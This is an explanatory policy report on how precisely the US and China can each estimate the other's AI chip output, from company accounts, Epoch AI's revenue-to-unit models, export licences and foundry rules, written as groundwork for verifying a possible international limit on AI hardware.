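# Unequal visibility into US and Chinese AI chip production, and what it means for mutual accounting

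## What would have to be counted, and who can see it now

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed for the heavy parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. American companies design most of them, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of the world's supply. Nvidia alone accounted for over 66% of AI computing capacity by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. Huawei, China's leading designer, gets its Ascend chips from a largely separate chain of plants because US export controls restrict its access to the Taiwanese manufacturer. If the two governments ever agreed to limit AI hardware, each would want to know how many chips the other was making, and outsiders now know the American number much better than the Chinese one.

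In mutual accounting, each state declares its AI chips, or its chip output, and the other can check the declaration. Unequal visibility is a difference in how precisely each state can know the other's output without the other's help. It makes mutual accounting harder to negotiate. If Beijing can already work out American output from published accounts, Washington gains most of the new information from an exchange of declarations, and Beijing may reasonably ask what it gets in return.

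### Why count chips at all

Nobody trains a leading AI model without thousands of AI chips, and few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reason from this that if governments can account for nearly all the chips, and confirm that those chips are doing something permitted, not much is left over for a secret project. They would rather track chips than hunt for data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of them probably without AI chips, and the authors expect developers to get better at splitting one training run across several sites, so a hidden site need not be big. (They think outside detection might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rest an agreement on it.)

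In their low-tech version, each country declares its sites and chips, inspectors check a random sample against the register, and cameras watch for declared chips leaving. New chips are easier to count because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the leading ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would likewise start monitoring at fabrication. Chips already in use are harder to count because there are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking in 2024.

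Chip production would still have to be estimated or counted under two alternatives that Scher and Thiergart discuss. In the first, export controls and tight security could preserve an American lead large enough that Washington need only regulate its own companies, at least for a while. The size of that lead depends on how much Huawei is producing, so somebody would still have to estimate Huawei's output. The second is secure hardware that would let a chip report its own location or stop it running without a licence, which in 2024 they put at least two years away. Inspectors would still need a production count to confirm that every new chip left the factory with the mechanism in place.

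### One AI chip, from design to server

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, spends a year or longer designing a chip, then sends files describing its physical layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC, which has most of its plants in Taiwan and is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei designs its chips in China and now relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make them.

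The layout becomes a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the material that the coating no longer covers, and the plant repeats the process layer by layer. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, this takes hundreds of steps. The usual measure of a plant's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

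Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Export controls keep these machines from SMIC, so it has to use older deep-ultraviolet ones and build up fine patterns through repeated exposures. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches roughly 224 million.

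After fabrication, a plant cuts the wafer into dies and tests them. Yield is the share of dies that work (the word is also used for the share of finished packages that work), and it falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random with density D, a die of area A has none with a probability of about e^(−DA). In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI, a process on which 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work would give only 12% working dies at 800 mm². This is likely why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 mm² in this year's Ascend 950. Because yield varies so much, a wafer count without a yield gives only a rough idea of the number of chips.

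A logic die does the arithmetic but needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies, is the most expensive component of a leading AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it and supply Nvidia. Huawei's domestic suppliers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are only beginning to produce HBM in volume. One version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has no HBM and probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory.

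Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one AI chip. The parts sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires that carry data between them. TSMC does this for Nvidia in Taiwan. An Nvidia Blackwell chip, for instance, holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei depends on packaging partners, presumably in China, where firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades.

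The finished chip then goes through final tests and onto a circuit board, and assemblers build the boards into servers. NVIDIA joins 72 Blackwell chips and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled system. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 weaker chips across 16 racks. NVIDIA says its supply chain is mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America.

Huawei's supply chain has relied more on foreign parts than this outline suggests. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. In 2024 Huawei evaded export controls by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also stockpiled foreign HBM before US restrictions on it took effect. Stockpiled dies and memory allow chip output to exceed the current production of parts. Epoch AI models Huawei as using up the rest of its stockpile in 2026.

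### What goes into the declaration

An agreement would have to define "chip". In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processors, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) outside China. He was counting dies, and each package contains two, so the number of finished AI chips was three million, as Epoch AI points out. If an agreement left the unit vague, counts could be off by a factor of two even if nobody cheated. The finished package is probably the best unit, because that is what people install and use. But a count of packages misses unpackaged dies and memory in storage, so a declaration would have to cover those as well.

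The number of chips a country makes also differs from the number it has. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Even a perfect count of Huawei's and SMIC's output would miss the smuggled chips, which a perfect count of Nvidia's output would include in the American total.

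Then there is the problem of adding unlike chips together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent, which takes Nvidia's widely used chip of 2023 and 2024 as the yardstick:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip with HBM, is rated at about 1,000 trillion, so a million 950DTs would count as roughly half a million H100-equivalents.

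H100-equivalents leave out memory speed and capacity. The 950DT moves data to and from its memory about as fast as an H100 does, so for work that spends most of its time fetching data, it may be worth closer to a whole H100 than to half of one. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory (141 GB against 80), but the extra memory doesn't raise its value in H100-equivalents.

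Software has the opposite effect, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent. Epoch AI thinks that, on balance, H100-equivalents currently overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in use.

The H100-equivalent is still a better measure than a bare count of chips, but its flaws matter for how a limit is written. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a newer index that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

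With those cautions, Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and 1.5 million Huawei chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated the Huawei figure by adding up the memory that Huawei could get from each source. By these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, which rises to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The average Nvidia chip is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip to about 0.6.

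Besides Nvidia, the American side includes Broadcom, which supplies Google with its in-house AI chips. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the full year.

Growth on this scale eases one of Scher and Thiergart's worries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when its chip database opened, put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is well above that. If growth continued, an agreement that counted new chips reliably but old ones badly would cover most of the world's computing power within a couple of years.

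### Who can see what

How well anyone can count these chips depends a lot on who is counting. The public, including officials in Beijing, can read Nvidia's quarterly filings with the US securities regulator, such as NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 April. NVIDIA (2026) reported $62.3 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 January, and an analyst who knows roughly what the chips sell for can use such a figure to estimate how many were sold. For Huawei, Epoch AI's sales database has to combine outside analysts' estimates. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) had a similar problem with data on computing clusters. They treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

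Visibility varies by company as well as by country. Epoch AI is least confident in its numbers for Amazon's in-house chips. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reports how many units it made and sold in its annual report. The gap in information about Chinese production is largely about Huawei, the company that matters most.

Governments with legal power over suppliers can demand records that companies never publish. Washington has that power over Nvidia and Micron, and friendly governments have it over TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML. Beijing has it over Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, which helps it count China's output but not US output. Even these records may not show who ends up with the chips. TSMC's records of the wafers that reached Huawei, for example, presumably listed Sophgo as the customer. Some of what investigators find later becomes public, and Epoch AI draws its evidence on the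 diversion of chips to China mainly from indictments and journalism.

Intelligence services have satellites, intercepts and human sources, so they don't depend on publications or cooperative suppliers. Scher and Thiergart add power-grid analysis and cyber operations as ways to look for undeclared data centers. How much either state has learned this way about the other's chip output is secret, so the gap in public knowledge does not show that the two governments face a gap of the same size.

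The main routes compare roughly like this:

| Route | What Beijing can learn about US-designed chips | What Washington can learn about Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts and statements | Nvidia's revenue every quarter and occasional unit totals; much less about Amazon | Unit totals for Cambricon; for Huawei, mostly analysts' estimates |
| Supplier, trade and licence records | Chips that enter China openly; no legal hold on TSMC or the Korean memory makers | Foreign wafers, memory and machines that Chinese firms buy; no legal hold on SMIC or CXMT |
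| Models based on inputs | A cross-check on the accounts | A range for Huawei's output, from wafers, yield and memory |
| Intelligence | Secret | Secret |
| Inspection by consent | Nothing without an agreement | Nothing without an agreement |

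## Company accounts as evidence of chip output

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but only occasionally discloses how many chips it has sold. To convert revenue into a chip count, an outsider has to estimate what each chip sold for. Epoch AI does this for most of the large American designers. In a few cases a company has later disclosed a total, which gives some idea of how far off the estimates can be.

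### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI begins by subtracting revenue from networking equipment, such as the switches and cables that connect chips, from Nvidia's data center revenue. The remaining "compute" revenue has made up 80–85% of the data center total in recent years. It includes a little software and rented computing time (about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024), so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111 billion over the next nine months.

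The next step is to split each quarter's revenue by model. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives disclose a fair amount of it when they discuss results with investors. They said that Blackwell, then the newest generation, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Epoch AI estimates the rest. It also treats sales of some minor products as zero, including those of the L40, a lower-grade data center chip, so the L40's revenue is counted as sales of better chips.

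Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by a price. Its price ranges come from press reports, analysts and a few remarks by Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive:

| Model | Year | Assumed price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 (the "Hopper" generation) | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
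| H20 (a weakened Hopper for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (upgraded Blackwell) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Nvidia sells some chips singly and others inside complete servers, so its revenue per chip can be higher than the price of a bare chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a rack of 72 B200s at $3.2–3.5 million, or at least $44,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack's price also counts as networking revenue. Epoch AI calls its B200 range "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

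A simplified calculation for the quarter that ended in October 2025 shows how the steps fit together. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives compute revenue of $43.03 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud services leaves about $41.7 billion. Nvidia said that the B300 brought in two-thirds of Blackwell revenue and that H20 sales were insignificant. If we ignore the remaining Hopper sales, B300 revenue was $27.8 billion, or between 570,000 and 730,000 chips at the prices above. The other $13.9 billion would buy 330,000 to 420,000 B200s. So Nvidia sold between 0.9 and 1.15 million Blackwell chips that quarter.

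In its own version, Epoch AI repeatedly draws prices and revenue shares at random from their ranges and reports the spread of the results. Across all the companies in its database, most of the 90% intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

### Checking the count against Huang's totals

In late 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. He counted Blackwell in dies, and his total is equivalent to 3 million packaged chips. Both figures run through October 2025 and exclude China.

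Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Hopper count is 7.5% too high and the Blackwell count about 15% too low. Their sum is within about 2% of Huang's 7 million, but the two errors would not cancel in a total measured in H100-equivalents, because a Blackwell chip does considerably more arithmetic than a Hopper.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips brought in about $126 billion, well above Huang's (probably rounded) $100 billion. That revenue would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, a million more than Huang claimed, or 4.2 million at about $30,000. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's total. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that a bug had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper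 count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and got almost the same count as before. This is a sensible way to reach a best estimate, but Huang's 4 million can't independently test a model that was adjusted to fit it.

Blackwell is a better test because Epoch AI left the mismatch uncorrected. Its estimate of 2.54 million packages implies about 5 million dies, but Huang said 6 million, and that gap is too large to be rounding. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited Hopper with some of Blackwell's revenue, missed sales of cheaper Blackwell variants, or set its Blackwell prices too high. An error of 15% is still a good result without access to Nvidia's order book, and the Chinese government could make the same calculation.

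### Google and Amazon

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until recently kept them mostly for itself. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, largely because of TPUs. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, and because it has been buying them for its own use, there is no sales revenue to divide by a price to estimate the number.

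Broadcom's revenue provides some evidence of Google's chip output, because Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. In 2025 Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion. Its executives have said that custom processors account for roughly 65% of that (most of the rest is networking), which gives about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of this to Google. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the $987 million that Meta, the other main customer, spent with Broadcom, which Meta disclosed only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

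Nobody publishes a price for a TPU either. Epoch AI builds one up from the estimated cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and remaining parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. At a 50% margin it sells for $2,000, so the same revenue represents 25% more chips. Epoch AI estimates a median price of $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU, close to two other estimates, but one research firm put it at $8,000. If that firm were right, Google would have got 50% more of these chips for the same money than the $12,000 price implies.

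The estimate also depends on which TPU models Broadcom was making at any given time. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI concluded that production had moved to newer models faster than it had assumed. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their total computing power by 36%. The change in computing power would matter far more for an agreement that set limits in H100-equivalents.

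The subtraction has become harder this year because Broadcom has more customers. It started on the first chip for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in the same quarter as it began shipping Google's newest TPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. It is also supplying TPUs for Anthropic, another AI developer, and custom chips for Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. An outsider now has to divide Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue ($16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026)) among several buyers, most of whom don't publish their share. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates about 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026.

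Amazon's Trainium chips provide the best outside test so far of an estimate of chip output, and the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. In early January 2026, Epoch AI published a figure of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million, then guessed those sites' share of the total and scaled up. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

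An analyst in Beijing who relied on public information about Amazon could have been wrong by 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, or about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly Huawei's entire output in 2024 and 2025, which totals 710,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimates.

AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, falls in between. It reports data center revenue, but this figure combines AI chips with ordinary server processors. There is little information to separate the two, apart from a statement that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could estimate only that AI chips made up 25–40% of data center revenue.

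### Timing, reporting formats and destinations

Revenue records a sale, which may come well after manufacture. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no revenue from its Rubin chips as of the quarter that ended in July 2026. In the following quarter, the first of production shipments, it booked nearly $20 billion. TSMC had probably begun making many of those chips before that quarter began in August. Unsold chips are counted in a company's inventory, and Nvidia's grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $25.8 billion in April. Epoch AI adjusts for these inventory changes when it estimates how many components the industry uses, but the adjustment is rough because the inventory figure is in dollars, at cost, and also covers gaming chips. If an agreement limited production, a company could keep making chips without selling them, and outsiders would see a larger dollar figure and have to guess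 what the inventory contained.

Nvidia can also change its reporting format. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, it went from five market segments to two, so Our World in Data (2026) had to reconcile two sets of categories in its chart of the company's revenue. More important for chip counting, Nvidia now splits data center revenue by type of customer instead of into compute and networking (NVIDIA, 2026). Its first release in the new format still gave compute revenue ($60.4 billion) "under the previous sub-markets", but its restated table of quarterly revenue does not list it.

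If Nvidia stopped reporting compute and networking revenue separately, Epoch AI would have to guess the split, which is the first step in its estimate. Networking rose from 16% of data center revenue in October 2025 to 20% six months later, so it isn't safe to assume a constant share. Data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). An error of five percentage points in the networking share would change the estimate of that quarter's compute revenue by $5.4 billion, or about 135,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each.

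Nvidia's accounts show even less about where the chips go. The new format separates "hyperscale" buyers (the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) from everyone else, but it has no figures for individual buyers. To estimate what each one owns, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's remarks about its biggest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the figure to about 13%.

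All this is evidence about who owns the chips, but an American company may install its chips in any country. Many chips also pass through server makers or distributors, and Epoch AI's ownership model doesn't explicitly include chips smuggled into China. Beijing can work out roughly how many chips Nvidia has sold, but it would need other evidence to know how many are in the United States.

### Huawei, Cambricon and SMIC

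Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, and the figures for its AI chip revenue come from the press. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports $7.5 billion for 2025 and says the company expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

If the 2025 figure of $7.5 billion is right, an average price of $7,000 would mean about 1.07 million chips, and $12,000 would mean 625,000. Epoch AI's best estimate for the year, about 800,000 chips, implies an average of $9,400, which is plausible, but so are somewhat higher or lower prices. Huang's two totals determined the average price of a Hopper, but Epoch AI has no such pair of figures for Huawei. It's also unclear whether the $7.5 billion includes servers. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a revenue-based count for Huawei, and the analysts' estimates it uses instead differ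 widely.

Cambricon, which trades on the Shanghai stock exchange, is far more open. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, but both totals combine its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, with small chips for devices outside data centers. To separate them, Epoch AI starts with 2024, when the report's growth rates imply that Cambricon produced 25,042 units and sold 38,943. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,042 were all Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,901 units sold were small chips. Dividing 2024 revenue from small chips by 13,901 gives a price of about 471 yuan per chip. At that price, 2025 revenue from small chips implies sales of about 7,200, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s sold that year.

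One step in this calculation looks uncertain, because the 2024 production and sales figures cover all product lines and some of the 13,901 may be chips that Cambricon had made earlier and sold from stock. But independent estimates also put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. The correction for 2025 is only about 6% of units sold, so even a large error in it wouldn't change the result much. Since a Blackwell count was 15% out, an American reader can probably count Cambricon's chips more precisely than a Chinese reader can count Nvidia's.

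Cambricon, however, is small. Epoch AI rates a Siyuan 590 at about a quarter of an H100, so Cambricon's 2025 sales come to roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, against an estimated 530,000 for Huawei. That may change if Cambricon meets its 2026 target of about 500,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reports this target and a yield of about 20% on the company's largest dies. The yield figure would be very useful for estimating Chinese output, but no annual report includes it. Two smaller designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, gave some further figures in the share prospectuses they published before listing in Shanghai.

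SMIC makes chips for both Huawei and Cambricon, so its accounts would be a natural place to look for a combined total. As a listed company, it reports revenue every quarter, but around 2022 it stopped breaking down wafer revenue by process generation. Even before then, it grouped its most advanced processes with an older one. TSMC still publishes revenue by process, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the supply of advanced wafers. If SMIC did the same, analysts would have a ceiling for its AI chip production, though they would still have to subtract Huawei's phone processors, which are made with the same family of processes.

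### What the law requires, and whether Beijing should believe it

US securities law requires Nvidia to publish accounts every quarter, to have the annual ones audited, and not to mislead investors about anything that matters to them. No general rule requires it to publish how many chips it sold. Huang gave his totals voluntarily, on a slide, in a unit of his own. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives also volunteered that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more GPUs by mid-2028. That figure is a plan, and given the unit on Huang's slide, "GPU" here could mean a package or a die. Amazon's "landed" could likewise mean delivered or already running.

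Mainland Chinese disclosure rules are stricter in one respect, requiring a listed company that mainly sells physical goods to state in its annual report how much it produced, sold and held in stock. This is presumably why Cambricon publishes its figures. The rule doesn't cover Huawei, which isn't listed.

Of the two companies that matter most, Nvidia is more transparent than Huawei. But Cambricon, a Chinese company, publishes more about its unit numbers than Google does, and the US government can read Cambricon's report as easily as the Chinese government can read Nvidia's.

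Beijing might also wonder whether American figures are true, because the companies that issue them have close dealings with the US government and the quarterly figures are unaudited. Chinese officials who expected Washington to cheat on an agreement would notice Section 13(b)(3) of the US Securities Exchange Act, which allows the head of a national security agency, acting on presidential authority, to release a company from its normal duty to keep accurate books.

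Faking Nvidia's accounts on a useful scale would be hard. To hide a tenth of its recent data center revenue, Nvidia would have to conceal almost $11 billion a quarter. The same money appears in other companies' accounts, as capital spending at Microsoft and Meta and as sales at TSMC and the Korean memory makers, and Taiwanese distributors report their revenue monthly. Auditors in several countries would have to miss the discrepancy or keep quiet about it. Epoch AI already compares Nvidia's sales with its customers' spending, and Chinese analysts could do the same.

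This protection is much weaker for chips that a company has made for its own use. Broadcom's revenue includes TPUs but combines them with other customers' chips. Amazon does more of the work on Trainium in-house, so even less of the money involved is publicly visible. Google and Amazon could keep their numbers private without falsifying anything by not publishing them, as Google already does with TPUs. An agreement that relied on company accounts would therefore have to require a unit count from both.

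## Trade, licence and factory records in allied supply chains

The US government can demand a chip count from Google or Amazon even if the company hasn't published one. It can also obtain records from foundries, toolmakers and memory suppliers. These records cover nearly every step in making an American-designed chip, but for a Chinese chip they cover only what was bought abroad.

### Export licences

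The main legal power is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the US Commerce Department license exports, attach conditions and inspect the books of companies under its jurisdiction. Exporters must keep their records for five years.

The controls also apply to foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to US law if its maker used certain American technology, software or machines. Leading AI chips are very hard to make without these, so TSMC needs US permission to send them to China. In December 2024 the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the rule to more chipmaking machines and to HBM (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, 2024).

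Licensing can also reveal how many American chips are shipped for use in the United States. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. To check this, BIS needs to know how many chips of that model were shipped for US use, which Nvidia's accounts don't show.

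A licence permits a shipment but does not show that it took place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. But no chips had reached the buyers by then, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to Chinese customers. Counting the approvals as deliveries would have overstated China's supply by more chips than Huawei made in 2025, by Epoch AI's best estimate.

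### What TSMC has to ask its customers

In the US rule on foundry due diligence, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), BIS told foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip made on a "16/14 nanometer" or newer process is a restricted AI chip. The 16/14 nanometer generation is about ten years old. A foundry can overcome the presumption in a few ways, most of which depend on the US government trusting the chip's designer or packager.

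BIS initially named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Others could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to let the foundry report on them. For authorized designers, the foundry reports product names and quantities sold to BIS every quarter. It also fills in a vetting form about the customer, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding firm or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

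The quarterly reports leave out the approved designers, which supply most of the world's AI chips, so TSMC does not routinely send Washington a count of Nvidia's chips under this rule. BIS says it may impose reporting on an approved designer that raises security concerns, and it could presumably get the same figures from Nvidia directly. An accounting agreement could extend the existing form to the 33 approved designers.

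For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule was in force. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a related Biden-era rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which also cast doubt on the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the government to settle the matter. According to the letter, foundries had generally complied anyway. In April 2026 BIS moved a deadline in the rule with *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status and lets a late-qualifying applicant remain authorized for only 180 days after applying.

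A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the foundry checks, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put several shipments on hold while it checked designers' compliance. TSMC has not confirmed the report. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

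The same rule creates new records on chips outside both countries. Exporters need a licence to supply a data center that gives Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. They must also obtain and keep information on how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data center refuses to provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

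### Machines and memory

Washington has less direct access to ASML's records. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a SemiAnalysis report, that the US routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its own equipment controls because their governments run separate ones. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so in practice American officials have to ask The Hague for the records. Dutch and Japanese rules have often come six months or more after the American ones, and some never came. Patel and colleagues say that one ASML model that can make Ascend-generation chips could still go to China, even to certain SMIC plants.

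Washington might learn more from ASML's service records than from the company's sales records. Engineers who maintain a lithography machine on site know where it is and probably have a good idea of how heavily the plant uses it. This information would help Washington estimate the maximum output of a Chinese plant. But the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict maintenance as well as sales, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. If that pressure succeeded, ASML's engineers would stop visiting Chinese plants, and Washington would lose the information from their visits.

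The US gets more regular information about foreign-owned plants in China. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix used to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants without individual licences. That privilege ended on 31 December 2025, and all three then received annual licences for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. The licences are of limited use for counting AI chips, because TSMC's Nanjing plant has only about 3% of the company's capacity and uses older processes.

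Licence records can leave out large sales, as South Korean memory exports to China show. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. These sales did not need an American licence, so BIS would have no licence record of them. Samsung's books and South Korean customs records would be the places to look for the total, which matters for estimating how many Ascend chips Huawei could finish later.

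Patel and colleagues say that after the deadline, the companies CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. A customs form might have accurately described these as chips without showing that the buyer wanted the memory. Patel and colleagues believed that this trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it, but that other routes might exist.

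### Chip-location law

As of 3 December 2026, no American law required AI chips to verify their location. The Chip Security Act, which is in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, would require this of exported chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes it and other chip bills as still pending. The head of one group that lobbies for such laws puts the chance that at least a couple of them pass as high as 65%.

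The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be a signal from the chip showing where it is, which would be the hardest method to evade according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Sworn statements or periodic site audits could also satisfy the bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first, and says that nuclear inspections are random or come at very short notice for this reason.

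The industry's trade association called the requirements potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that can show which country a customer's chips are in.

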